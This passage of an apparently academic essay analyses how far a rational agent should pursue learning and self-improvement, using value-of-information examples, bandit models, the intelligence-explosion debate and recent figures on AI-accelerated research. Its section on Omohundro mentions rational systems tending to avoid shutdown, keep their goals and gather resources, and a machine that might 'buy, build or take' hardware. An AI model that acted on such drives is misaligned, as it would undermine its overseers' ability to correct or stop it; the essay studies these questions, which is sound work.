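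Higher stakes also don't add value to information that would not change the agent's choice. A single report from a scout who is right 55 per cent of the time could not change the chess robot's opening, so it would be worth nothing even if every game were worth a million times as much.

However, reports that are worthless individually can be valuable together. Starting from even odds, two encouraging reports from 55 per cent scouts would raise the chance that the opponent hasn't studied to 59.9 per cent, just short of the 60 per cent at which the robot switches, so one or two reports are worth nothing. Three would raise it to about 65 per cent, and the robot could then expect to win about 5.23 of its ten games with the sharp opening instead of 5. All three reports are encouraging about 13 per cent of the time, so the set is worth 0.13 × 0.23 ≈ 0.03 wins. If each report costs 0.05 wins, the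 set costs 0.15 and the robot should not buy it. If the value of every game rose a thousandfold while the cost of a report stayed the same, the set would be worth as much as 30 wins were before, or about 200 times its cost. Higher stakes may therefore lead an agent to rely heavily on a source it would otherwise ignore.

### What it means for the stakes to overwhelm the cost

If the cost of each step stays fixed and study can reduce any error, high enough stakes justify any level of accuracy. In the rod example, a typical error of 0.01 is worth aiming for when S is 100 million, an error of 0.001 when S is a trillion, and an error of 0.0001 when S is 10,000 trillion. Each tenfold improvement requires stakes 10,000 times as high.

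The no-limit claim requires the stronger premise that some particular stakes would justify every further improvement. No finite stakes do this if each step sacrifices at least some fixed amount of utility, because the total gain still to come eventually falls below that amount. Infinite stakes would not help either. If success were worth infinitely much, a plan with a 1 per cent chance of success and one with a 99 per cent chance would both have infinite expected utility, so expected utility would give the agent no reason to prefer the more accurate plan.

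An agent that eventually stops gathering evidence can still go far beyond the point where a person would stop. If a machine could take each measurement with a millionth of the resources we need, it should take a thousand times as many for the same stakes. If it were consulting scouts who are each right 80 per cent of the time about a single question, the same reduction would add only about 60 reports. So even when we know the stakes, Thorstad's question of how far an agent would pursue something useful has no single answer for thinking. The answer also depends on how many decisions the agent has to make, whether further small gains in accuracy are still useful, and what else the agent could do with its resources.

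## Whether a long future makes it rational to keep learning

High stakes can come from one enormous decision or from a long run of ordinary ones. The rod-cutting machine measured a gap in order to cut a single rod. If it had to cut N rods for gaps of the same size, one set of measurements would serve them all, and the best number of measurements would be

best n = σ√(NS/c)

With σ and c still equal to 1 and S at 10,000, the best number rises from 100 for one rod to 1,000 for a hundred rods and 10,000 for ten thousand. The reply from a long future is that an agent will use what it learns again and again if it acts for a very long time, so it should learn almost everything that matters to it early on, before it does much else.

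How much a long future counts depends on how much the agent cares about later results. Economists describe this with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a benefit for each period it has to wait. A patient agent has a δ close to 1. A benefit of 1 in every period from now on is worth

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ)

which is 10 if δ is 0.9 and 100 if δ is 0.99. A machine that will cut one rod in every period forever can therefore put 1/(1 − δ) in place of N. With δ at 0.99, it should take 1,000 measurements at the start. Only if δ were exactly 1 would no finite number be enough.

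### A small gain in safety against a long delay

The best support for the reply comes from an argument about the far future in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates how many possible lives are lost when humanity delays settling the stars around it. The paper assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has 10¹³ stars. Each could power about 10⁴² computer operations a second, and simulating a human mind would take about 10¹⁷. On these figures, every century of delay loses about 10³⁸ possible lives, or 10²⁹ a second. Even counting only biological people, at ten billion to a star, each second of delay loses more than 10¹³ lives.

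Bostrom concluded that we should not hurry, because whether settlement happens at all matters far more than when. Galaxies last for billions of years, while we could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. He calculated that cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million years is 1 per cent of a billion.

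Bostrom was writing about technology and addressing utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being. His comparison also applies to any agent with a similar goal that could raise its chance of success by thinking first. If the agent has a billion years ahead of it, it loses about a billionth of what it hopes for by delaying a year, so a year of thinking is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about one in a billion.

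Such an agent would still eventually stop thinking and act. Suppose its plan has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and each year of thought halves the remaining risk but uses a billionth of the time available. The 26th year reduces the risk by slightly more than a billionth and the 27th by slightly less, so the agent should think for 26 years. If the risk fell more slowly, to 10/n per cent after n years (5 per cent after two, 3.3 per cent after three), it should think for about 10,000 years, which is a hundred-thousandth of the time available.

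The result requires an aggregative goal, under which one more good life, or one more paperclip, counts for as much however many there are already. The goal must also give later benefits nearly the same weight as earlier ones. Bostrom thought that a goal could meet these conditions only in part, for example with some discounting, and still support his conclusion, but the conclusion would not hold at ordinary discount rates. If δ is 0.99 for each year, a year's delay loses 1 per cent of the total value, so a percentage point of safety is worth about one year of delay instead of 10 million. The agent that halves its risk each year should then think for three years instead of 26.

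Bostrom also considered utilitarians who care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. They have to balance safety against speed, because those people might die of old age before anyone reached the stars. Gallow's milk-fetching machine is a more extreme case, since its goal loses value with every minute.

### Experiments that cost a payoff

In Bostrom's comparison, the agent thinks first and acts afterwards. But an agent can learn many things only by acting, and it then gives up whatever it would have gained from a more reliable action.

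The standard model of this is the two-armed bandit, named after a slot machine with two levers. Suppose the chess robot will play forever, and its familiar opening wins 60 per cent of games. A new opening has an unknown chance of winning, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. That chance averages 50 per cent, so trying the new opening once loses a tenth of a win on average. But if the new opening turns out to be better, the robot can use it in every later game.

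The statistician John Gittins solved this problem in the 1970s. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, gives the solution as a number, now called the Gittins index, for each unknown option:

G = max over stopping rules of (expected discounted payoff before stopping) / (expected discounted time before stopping)

A stopping rule is any rule for giving up that depends only on what has happened so far. The index is also the sure payoff that would make the agent indifferent between the known option and the unknown one. According to *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017), the agent should therefore experiment while the index is above the known option's sure payoff and avoid the unknown option once the index is below it. With several unknown options, the agent should choose the one with the highest index.

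The table gives published values for an option like the new opening. The values for δ = 0.75 come from Gittins's 1979 paper, as quoted in the glossary entry *Gittens Index* (2019). Those for δ = 0.9 come from Weber, and those for δ = 0.99 come from *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015).

| Results so far | Average chance of winning | Index, δ = 0.75 | Index, δ = 0.9 | Index, δ = 0.99 |
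|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5000 | 0.6211 | 0.7029 | 0.8699 |
| One loss | 0.3333 | 0.4256 | 0.5001 | 0.7005 |
| Two losses | 0.2500 | 0.3182 | 0.3796 | 0.5671 |

The index is always higher than the average chance of winning, and the difference is how much the agent should be willing to give up to learn. With a familiar opening that wins 60 per cent of games, all three robots should try the new one. If it loses, the first two should go back to the familiar opening at once, while the third should go back only after a second loss. The third robot gives the future ten times as much weight in total as the robot with δ at 0.9, but this justifies only one more try.

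The index also reduces the work of deciding how much to learn. Villar and colleagues compare it with the usual method, which evaluates every combination of results across all the options. By their formulas, a doctor choosing among three treatments and looking 100 patients ahead would need about 1.1 billion calculations with the usual method and 4,851 with the index.

### Stopping while still wrong

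Edwards (2019) points out in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* that a switch to the known option is permanent. While the robot plays its familiar opening, it learns nothing more about the new one, so it never gets a reason to switch back.

The robot can therefore be permanently wrong about the new opening. If the new opening would really win 80 per cent of games, the robot with δ at 0.9 has a one-in-five chance of losing the first game and never using that opening again. The robot with δ at 0.99 has a one-in-25 chance of losing the first two and doing the same. Neither robot has reasoned badly, because after one loss the probability that the new opening is better falls from 40 to 16 per cent, which is too low to justify another trial for the less patient robot.

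Economists call this incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied the bandit model to a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. According to the summary in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), he showed that a seller with a finite set of prices may never learn the true demand, even when following the best possible policy. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, and Aghion, Bolton, Harris and Jullien (1991) reached similar conclusions for much wider ranges of choice. Easley and Kiefer proved that, under general conditions, the agent's beliefs eventually settle down, but not always on the truth. The best policy leads to complete learning in only some of their cases.

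An example from Harrison and colleagues shows how a seller can fail to learn which of two demand curves is correct. On the first curve, a customer buys at price p with probability 1.4 − 0.9p, and on the second with probability 0.8 − 0.3p. Both curves give a probability of one half at a price of 1, so sales at that price never help the seller tell them apart. But 1 is also the price that maximizes expected revenue from the next customer if the seller thinks the second curve is twice as likely as the first. A seller with that belief who considered only the next customer would charge 1 forever and earn 0.50 per customer on average. A seller who knew the correct curve could earn 0.54 if it were the first or 0.53 if it were the second.

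A patient seller would experiment. Charging 1.33 to one customer loses 0.056 in expected revenue, but the result changes the seller's beliefs enough to add about 0.0018 to the expected revenue from every later customer. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if δ is above about 0.97. But in 1984 the economist Andrew McLennan showed that even a seller with the best long-term policy can end up charging an uninformative price forever. According to Harrison and colleagues, discounting is crucial to this result.

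Simulated clinical trials provide some evidence of how much learning the best policy gives up. Villar and colleagues used bandit rules to decide which treatment each simulated patient received. More patients got the better treatment than in an ordinary randomised trial, but the trials had much less statistical power to detect a real difference between the treatments. A rule that is good for the patients in the trial soon stops assigning them the treatment that seems worse, so the trial collects little data on it.

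### What happens as the agent becomes more patient

The reply is right that greater patience strengthens the case for learning. However many games the new opening has lost, some chance remains that it is better than the familiar one, and the robot could find out in a limited number of games. As δ approaches 1, the total weight of later games grows without bound, so for any given number of losses, another trial is worthwhile if δ is close enough to 1.

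But the necessary patience rises very quickly. After ten straight losses, another trial of the new opening sacrifices about half a win. Even perfect knowledge of that opening's chances would add only 1.4 millionths of a win to each later game. To justify the trial, the robot would have to give weight to more than 350,000 future games, which means a δ above 0.999997. Each further loss multiplies the necessary number of games by more than two and a half. As with the scouts and the size of the stakes, an enormously longer future justifies gathering only a little more evidence. At any δ below 1, the robot should give up the new opening for good after some number of straight losses.

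The case is different for an agent that doesn't discount at all and cares only about its long-run average payoff. A single experiment doesn't lower that average, because one choice has no effect on an average over infinitely many. Villar and colleagues note that a rule whose average payoff always approaches that of the best option must try every option infinitely often. This is the closest that bandit theory comes to the no-limit claim. Even so, experiments take up a shrinking share of the agent's time. The statisticians Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that the number of times such an agent has to try a worse option grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices it makes, so going from a thousand choices to a million roughly doubles it.

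For the case with only two possible demand curves, Harrison and colleagues modified the short-sighted seller's policy so that it avoids prices close to the uninformative one. The seller then finds the right curve very quickly, and the total revenue lost to ignorance stays below a fixed amount however many customers arrive. The reply succeeds completely in cases like this, because the question is small enough for early learning to be nearly complete, and the seller then has no reason to keep learning.

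### Exploring until something goes wrong

So far, a failed experiment has lost the agent one payoff. Some experiments could end everything.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that never stop exploring. Such an agent is guaranteed, in every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate, to eventually act as well as possible from the position it has reached. In the strong version of the guarantee, the agent's shortfall from the best possible performance goes to zero. In the weak version, only the average shortfall over time has to go to zero.

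They proved that this guarantee is ruinous under two conditions:

- The real environment has no "heaven", meaning no course of action that brings the agent close to the greatest possible reward forever.
- Destruction stays within reach. Some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a certain series of actions would destroy the agent with at least some fixed probability.

An agent with the strong guarantee must then try everything infinitely often, including dangerous actions. If it tried some series of actions only 50 times, it would break its guarantee in a possible world that looks exactly like the real one until the 51st attempt, which leads to heaven. If each attempt at a dangerous action has a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a one-in-22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. The agent can avoid eventual destruction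 only by losing the power to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that has lost that power has probably lost most of its other powers too. The weak guarantee leads to nearly the same result.

The guarantee covers every possible world, however improbable, and an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to want it. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out on a great deal every day.

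In their example of a more sensible agent, the discount factor δ is 0.9. A safe action always pays ½. A doubtful action pays nothing before some unknown date and 1 from then on. There is an even chance that the date will never come. At the start, the agent thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the doubtful action already pays. Trying it once is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. But if it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever pay drops to 1 in 103. Trying again later would then be worth at most 0.455, which is less than the safe action's 0.5, so the agent should stop. An agent with δ at 0.995 would eventually try once more.

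That extra persistence disappears when the experiment is dangerous. Suppose an agent receives v in each period. An experiment will destroy it with probability d. If it survives, there is a probability q that its payoff rises by g for good. Leaving aside the period that the experiment takes up, it is worth doing if

(1 − d)(v + qg) > v

which means that d must be less than qg/(v + qg). If v and g are both ½ and q is 1 per cent, the agent should accept a risk of slightly less than 1 per cent. The discount factor does not appear in this formula, because a longer future increases what the agent could gain and what it could lose in the same proportion. The reply from a long future therefore gives no support to dangerous learning. Following Bostrom's comparison, it supports waiting a very long time for a safe way to learn the same thing.

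Cohen and colleagues propose one such way. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a person, and asks the mentor for help more often when it expects to learn more from the help. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor and almost stops asking. It can almost stop because its initial uncertainty, measured in bits, is finite, which limits how much it has to learn.

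### When knowledge goes out of date

All these models assume that the facts stay the same. In a restless bandit problem, the options change even while the agent isn't using them. Baas, Boucherie and Braaksma (2023), in *A Sampling-Based Gittins Index Approximation*, note that choosing the option with the highest Gittins index is then not guaranteed to be best. The chess robot's decision to abandon an opening would also no longer be permanent, since an opening that lost last year may win against opponents who have stopped preparing for it.

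A changing world gives the agent a reason to go on learning forever, but it also makes each piece of knowledge less valuable. Suppose the rod-cutting machine cuts one rod a day and doesn't discount the future. If the size of the gap never changed, no finite number of measurements would be enough. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each day that the gap changes to a new, unrelated size, and that the machine notices each change. Each set of measurements is then useful for ten rods on average. The machine should take 316 measurements after each change, or an average of about 32 a day, for as long as it exists.

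The total number of measurements has no limit, but the machine never measures a gap more accurately than it did the first time, and it uses the same modest share of its resources for measuring every year. It therefore supports the no-limit claim only in the sense that it never stops learning.

### Reasons to think later

A patient agent may also have a reason to put off its thinking. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) applied this idea to whole civilisations in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. Erasing one bit of computer memory takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. At half the temperature, the same energy can erase twice as many bits. Since the universe cools as it expands, they suggested that an advanced civilisation might gather resources now, sleep until the universe is much colder, and only then do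 most of its thinking. They called this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through the hot season, and noted that it might explain why we see no sign of other civilisations.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) replied in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that waiting gains nothing. They argue that when a computer erases a bit, it has to put the disorder somewhere else. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković assumed that it must go into the cold background of space. But the universe still contains vast amounts of matter that isn't yet as disordered as it could be, and this matter can absorb one bit of disorder for each bit erased, whatever the temperature of space. A civilisation can therefore do this part of its thinking now just as well as later.

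This reply doesn't remove more ordinary reasons to wait. Suppose a calculation would take ten years on today's computers, and computers double in speed every year. An agent that waits three years and then buys a machine eight times as fast will have its answer after four and a quarter years. Or suppose an agent has a fixed budget that buys more thinking each year, and the benefit is proportional to the amount of thinking. The agent should wait another year whenever that amount will grow by more than 1/δ − 1, which is about 11 per cent when δ is 0.9 and just over 1 per cent when δ is 0.99. An agent that didn't discount at all would put off its thinking for as long as there was any growth.

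## Lasting self-improvement as an investment

An agent can improve its own reasoning instead of waiting for better computers. Such a change helps with every later decision, so the agent can judge it as an investment, the way a company would judge a new machine.

Suppose the change costs K now and adds b to the agent's payoff in every later period. To an agent with discount factor δ, those gains are worth

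b(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = bδ/(1 − δ)

so, leaving aside the danger that the change damages the agent's goals, the agent should make it if

bδ/(1 − δ) ≥ K

If b is 1 and K is 50, an agent should accept the improvement only if δ is above about 0.98. The gains are worth 19 when δ is 0.95 and 99 when δ is 0.99. By contrast, spending 50 on extra thought about a single decision to gain 1 is a loss, however patient the agent is.

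The formula assumes that the change takes no resources to run and stays useful forever. If a new algorithm needs extra memory that takes 0.6 off the gain in each period, the net gain is only 0.4, which is worth about 40 when δ is 0.99, and the change is no longer worthwhile. Nor is it worthwhile if there is a 5 per cent chance in each period that something better will replace it. The agent should then use 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405 in place of δ, and the gains are worth about 16. However, an improvement in reasoning often stays useful after the facts it was applied to have changed. The rod-cutting machine has to measure again whenever the gap changes, but a more efficient way of measuring helps with every new gap.

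Some improvements multiply an agent's output rather than adding a fixed amount. Suppose a machine has to stop work for T periods to make a change, and afterwards produces 10 per cent more in every period. The change is worth making if 1.1 × δ^T is greater than 1, where δ is the discount factor. This allows a stoppage of up to 9 periods when δ is 0.99 and up to 95 when δ is 0.999. The condition doesn't depend on the machine's present output, so after 20 such improvements the machine has as much reason to make the next one as it had to make the first, provided that the next one takes the same time and adds the same percentage.

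### A series of improvements

Later improvements will usually differ from earlier ones. In the table, each improvement adds half as much as the one before, and the agent has to make them in order. Its δ is 0.999, so a lasting gain of 1 per period is worth 999.

| Improvement | Gain in each later period | What the gain is worth | Cost, if fixed | Cost, if it falls by 60% each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
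| First | 1 | 999 | 50 | 50 |
| Second | 0.5 | 500 | 50 | 20 |
| Third | 0.25 | 250 | 50 | 8 |
| Fourth | 0.125 | 125 | 50 | 3.2 |
| Fifth | 0.0625 | 62 | 50 | 1.3 |
| Sixth | 0.0313 | 31 | 50 | 0.5 |

If the cost stays at 50, the agent should make five improvements and stop. An agent with δ = 0.9999, which gives the future ten times as much weight, should make eight. The first agent loses little by stopping, since its five improvements add 1.94 per period, while the infinite series would add 2.

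If each improvement also reduces the resources needed for the next one by 60 per cent, the resources needed fall faster than the gain. The agent then has no reason to stop until it reaches some other limit, such as a minimum amount of energy that any change might require. But the gains never add up to more than 2, so an agent could satisfy the no-limit claim without ever becoming much better at anything.

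Falling costs also give an agent a reason to look several improvements ahead. For an agent with δ at 0.978, the first improvement is worth 44 and costs 50, so the agent would never begin if it judged each improvement separately. But if it makes one improvement in each period, the whole series is worth about 87 and costs about 82. The agent recovers its early loss only at the fourth improvement.

So whether a patient agent eventually stops improving itself depends on how costs and gains change as it uses its improved intelligence to look for the next improvement. If costs fall at least as fast as gains, it can continue; otherwise it will eventually stop. To become vastly more intelligent, it also needs gains that don't shrink too quickly.

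### The dispute over reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. A chain of reactions dies out if k is below 1 and grows for as long as the conditions last if k is above 1. In the halving series k is ½, so an initial gain of 1 grows to at most 1/(1 − ½) = 2.

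With a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons in Fermi's reactor doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because a few neutrons came out late. With the same k and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thought delays would matter for machines too. A program that can rewrite its own software or rent more computers can reinvest its gains at once, while one that needs new chip factories has to wait for them.

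He described three positions on the size of k:

- Below 1. Most problems need exponentially more computing for each further step in performance. If a machine invests w units of work and gets back log(w), reinvesting the return hardly helps. With a million units, the first reinvestment raises the return by about a millionth.
- Slightly above 1. The world economy is full of intelligent people who reinvest what they discover, and for many decades it has grown at a roughly steady percentage rate. Machines might raise that rate without changing the pattern.
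- Well above 1. Human evolution did not need exponentially more selection for each substantial gain in intelligence. And people have never been able to use the proceeds of farming, science or computing to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons, as a machine could.

Yudkowsky then defended the third position, though he admitted that this summary of evolution was very oversimplified. The point about human brains is his best argument because it explains why the economic record might be a poor guide. All the growth in that record came from researchers whose minds stayed much the same.

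*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes the opposing case. The hypothesis is that accelerating growth will quickly lead to an intelligence explosion. Thorstad doubts this mainly because good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind this fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014.

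One reply is that machines would be better researchers than we are. Thorstad partly agrees, because machines can keep track of much larger bodies of knowledge. But he argues that easy discoveries run out because of the nature of the problem, no matter who is working on it, so replacing human researchers with machines would not restore them.

Thorstad's own example of computer chips shows both the strength of this argument and its limits. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled between 21 and 22 times, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. Suppose machines had done the research while running on the chips they were designing, and had worked twice as fast after each doubling. Each doubling would then have taken only 1.14/2 = 57 per cent as long as the one before, so progress would have accelerated even though the research became steadily harder,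 as he says it did.

Thorstad's first answer to a calculation like this is that some parts of the work wouldn't speed up. Factories would still take time to build, and experiments would still take time to run. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and one-tenth can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Yudkowsky argues that a rational agent, unlike a heap of uranium, will look for ways round such obstacles. That makes bottlenecks less permanent, but it doesn't show that a way round always exists or is worth the resources it would take.

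Thorstad's second answer is that machines don't become more intelligent in proportion to the speed of their chips. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves, in which exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in performance. For an agent in this position, each improvement brings the same gain but costs twice as much as the last. With δ at 0.999, a gain of 1 and a first cost of 50, the agent should stop after five improvements, the same number as when the gains halved and the cost stayed fixed. Its total gain is 5 instead of 1.94, though, and it could continue if the price of computing halved between improvements.

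Thorstad also examines the arguments for fast growth one by one. Chalmers supposes that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence always leads to at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The only evidence Thorstad finds for this is the difference between Alan Turing and an average person, which comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

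Bostrom offered a formula in 2014:

rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty of further improvement

If the effort grows in proportion to the machine's intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumed that the difficulty falls as intelligence rises. In his example, intelligence then approaches infinity within 18 months. To support this assumption, he supposed that past progress in computing came from a roughly constant research effort. Thorstad points out that the effort had grown enormously, so the same history suggests that the difficulty rises.

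Thorstad argues persuasively that nobody has shown rapid, sustained acceleration to be likely. He gives much less reason to think that a rational agent would stop early. Investments can be well worth making even if each yields less than the last, and a patient agent doesn't need its intelligence to grow quickly. We also can't tell from his historical cases how much a self-improving researcher would gain from its own discoveries, because the researchers in those cases were people.

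### One condition for both sides

Economists have since put the two forces into a single formula. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. They measure each link with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if

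(effect of better algorithms on the rate of discovery) + (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) × (effect of AI capability on the rate of discovery) > 1

The first term covers Thorstad's point, because it falls as ideas become harder to find. The product covers Yudkowsky's point, because it measures how much a smarter machine helps with the next discovery. Suppose the first term is 0.4, and algorithms that are 1 per cent better make AI 0.8 per cent more capable. If AI that is 1 per cent more capable speeds up discovery by 0.5 per cent, the total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and growth gradually slows. If it speeds up discovery by 1 per cent, the total is 1.2, and growth accelerates.

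These numbers could change. If a training method consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing, making one a thousand times as efficient cuts the total by slightly less than half. Further gains in that process then save very little more computing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of its own development that it is good at, and then progress slows until the other parts improve. AI might also become excellent at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work.

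Their rough calibration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. On these figures, the feedback is about 60 per cent as strong as it would need to be. Feedback of that strength is still significant, because if each gain leads to another 0.6 times as large, the total is 2.5 times the first gain.

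Two of the economists called the calibration very loose in a note published by METR (2026), which assesses risks from advanced AI. They considered several reasons an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and computing, and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They concluded that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a similar threshold by dividing the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research becomes harder. Spending more money or hiring more people speeds up progress without changing this ratio. A field can therefore advance quickly while the ratio is below 1, or pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Burtsev also confirms that delay limits how fast gains multiply. If the ratio is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to reach the next generation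 of AI, no amount of research can make gains multiply by more than 1.5 every six months.

An industry may also meet the threshold even if no company in it does. Suppose each unit of progress at either of two companies leads to 0.7 more units at the same company and 0.4 at the other. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but the two together could, because each unit leads to 1.1 more in total.

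### What AI companies get for their money

The best evidence about present returns comes from companies that use AI to develop better AI. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

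Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress may require far more than doubling research work. A model's capability depends on computing as well as algorithms, so algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Discovering better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the work, so researchers must get four to nine times as much done. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra puts the necessary increase by now at about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

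If Cotra is right, both sides of the dispute can find support here. Ten times the research work would yield only twice the progress, which is a steeply diminishing return, and the help from AI would have to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. The doubling is also compatible with feedback too weak to sustain itself, since feedback at 60 per cent of the necessary strength could more than double progress.

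OpenAI has published figures on its researchers' use of coding agents, AI programs that write and run code by themselves. The median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from close to zero in February 2026 to roughly $600 by late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) reproduced. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such measures, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

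OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), showed that the returns were uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. This uneven pattern leads Cunningham and colleagues to expect growth spurts.

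Programs that modify themselves allow a more direct comparison of cost and gain. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code, tests the new versions and builds on those that work. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, which a company would recover over 22,000 tasks if the improvement was worth a dollar a task. The agent changed only the code that directs its underlying language model, which may allow less improvement than changing the model itself.

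A more recent program, autoresearch, looks for faster ways to train a language model. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that about 700 attempts yielded 20 changes worth keeping, which together cut the training time needed to match the older model GPT-2 by 11 per cent. If each attempt took a twentieth as much computing as a full training run, the search used as much as 35 full runs, and the changes would have to be used in about 320 runs to save that much. But if the same changes worked on a model that took a thousand times as much computing to train, they would save the equivalent of 110 of the smaller runs in a single use. The changes did carry over to a model twice as deep. Returns to research therefore depend heavily on how widely the results will be used, which favours large companies and, by the same reasoning, agents with much work ahead of them.

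All these figures measure what improvement returns to the companies that pay for it. They are evidence about the gain b and the cost K in the break-even condition, but not about the δ of any AI system or whether it has goals that its own improvement would serve. Anthropic and OpenAI choose the goal, provide the computers and decide when to stop, and the coding agents give up nothing of their own when they spend a day improving a training method.

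### Omohundro's stages

Omohundro's later work also distinguishes the system from whatever improves it. Omohundro called a system rationally shaped if a rational designer, choosing among all the programs that fit within certain limits on memory and time, would pick it to maximize expected utility. The designer need not be a person. In Omohundro's slides on the subject, evolution shapes organisms to survive and replicate, economies shape companies to make profits, and a self-improving machine shapes itself.

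The best design changes as the limits on computing loosen. The simplest system always does the same thing, which is ideal if, for example, food always lies to the left. With more computing, the best system responds to what it senses, then learns from experience, remembers particular events, and deliberates. Next it reasons about its own reasoning. It models and improves itself only after that, and full rationality is the final stage.

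A small example shows why self-improvement might come so late. Suppose the machinery for self-improvement uses 20 units of a system's computing power and makes the rest 25 per cent more productive. A system with R units then does as much work as 1.25 × (R − 20) units would without the machinery. This is more than R only if R is above 100, so the best design for a smaller system leaves the machinery out.

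The slides state that every limited AI "will want to do this", while fully rational systems have no need to. The claim about fully rational systems is true for the same reason that better reasoning couldn't help the ideal machine in Gallow's models. The results that Omohundro lists as theorems about rational systems concern keeping one's goals, avoiding shutdown and gathering resources, not self-improvement. The argument that AIs will seek to improve themselves therefore applies only to imperfect agents, which are also the only agents for which thinking has a cost.

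The first half goes too far, even on Omohundro's own model. In his slides, he compares simple and complex environments and suggests ranking tasks by how much computing the simplest ideal agent for each one needs. A machine that only ever has to move left to get food is extremely limited, but no improvement would get it more food. It also cannot work out that it could be different. Omohundro's claim is more plausible for a system that can already reason about its own reasoning and faces tasks it handles badly.

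Omohundro conjectured that self-improving minds come close to the best possible mind for their computing resources. If he is right, even a very patient machine would eventually need more hardware to improve further, which it would have to buy, build or take.

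## Risks of self-modification and substitutes for it

An agent may have reason not to improve its mind even when it has ample resources to do so. The change might damage its goals, or someone else might be able to make equally good decisions for it using fewer resources.

The break-even condition for a lasting improvement compared a cost of K now with a gain of b in every later period. Suppose there is also a probability r that the change alters what the agent is trying to do, so that it never again produces anything of value by its present goals. If the agent was getting v in each period, it should make the change only if

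((1 − r)b − rv) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ K

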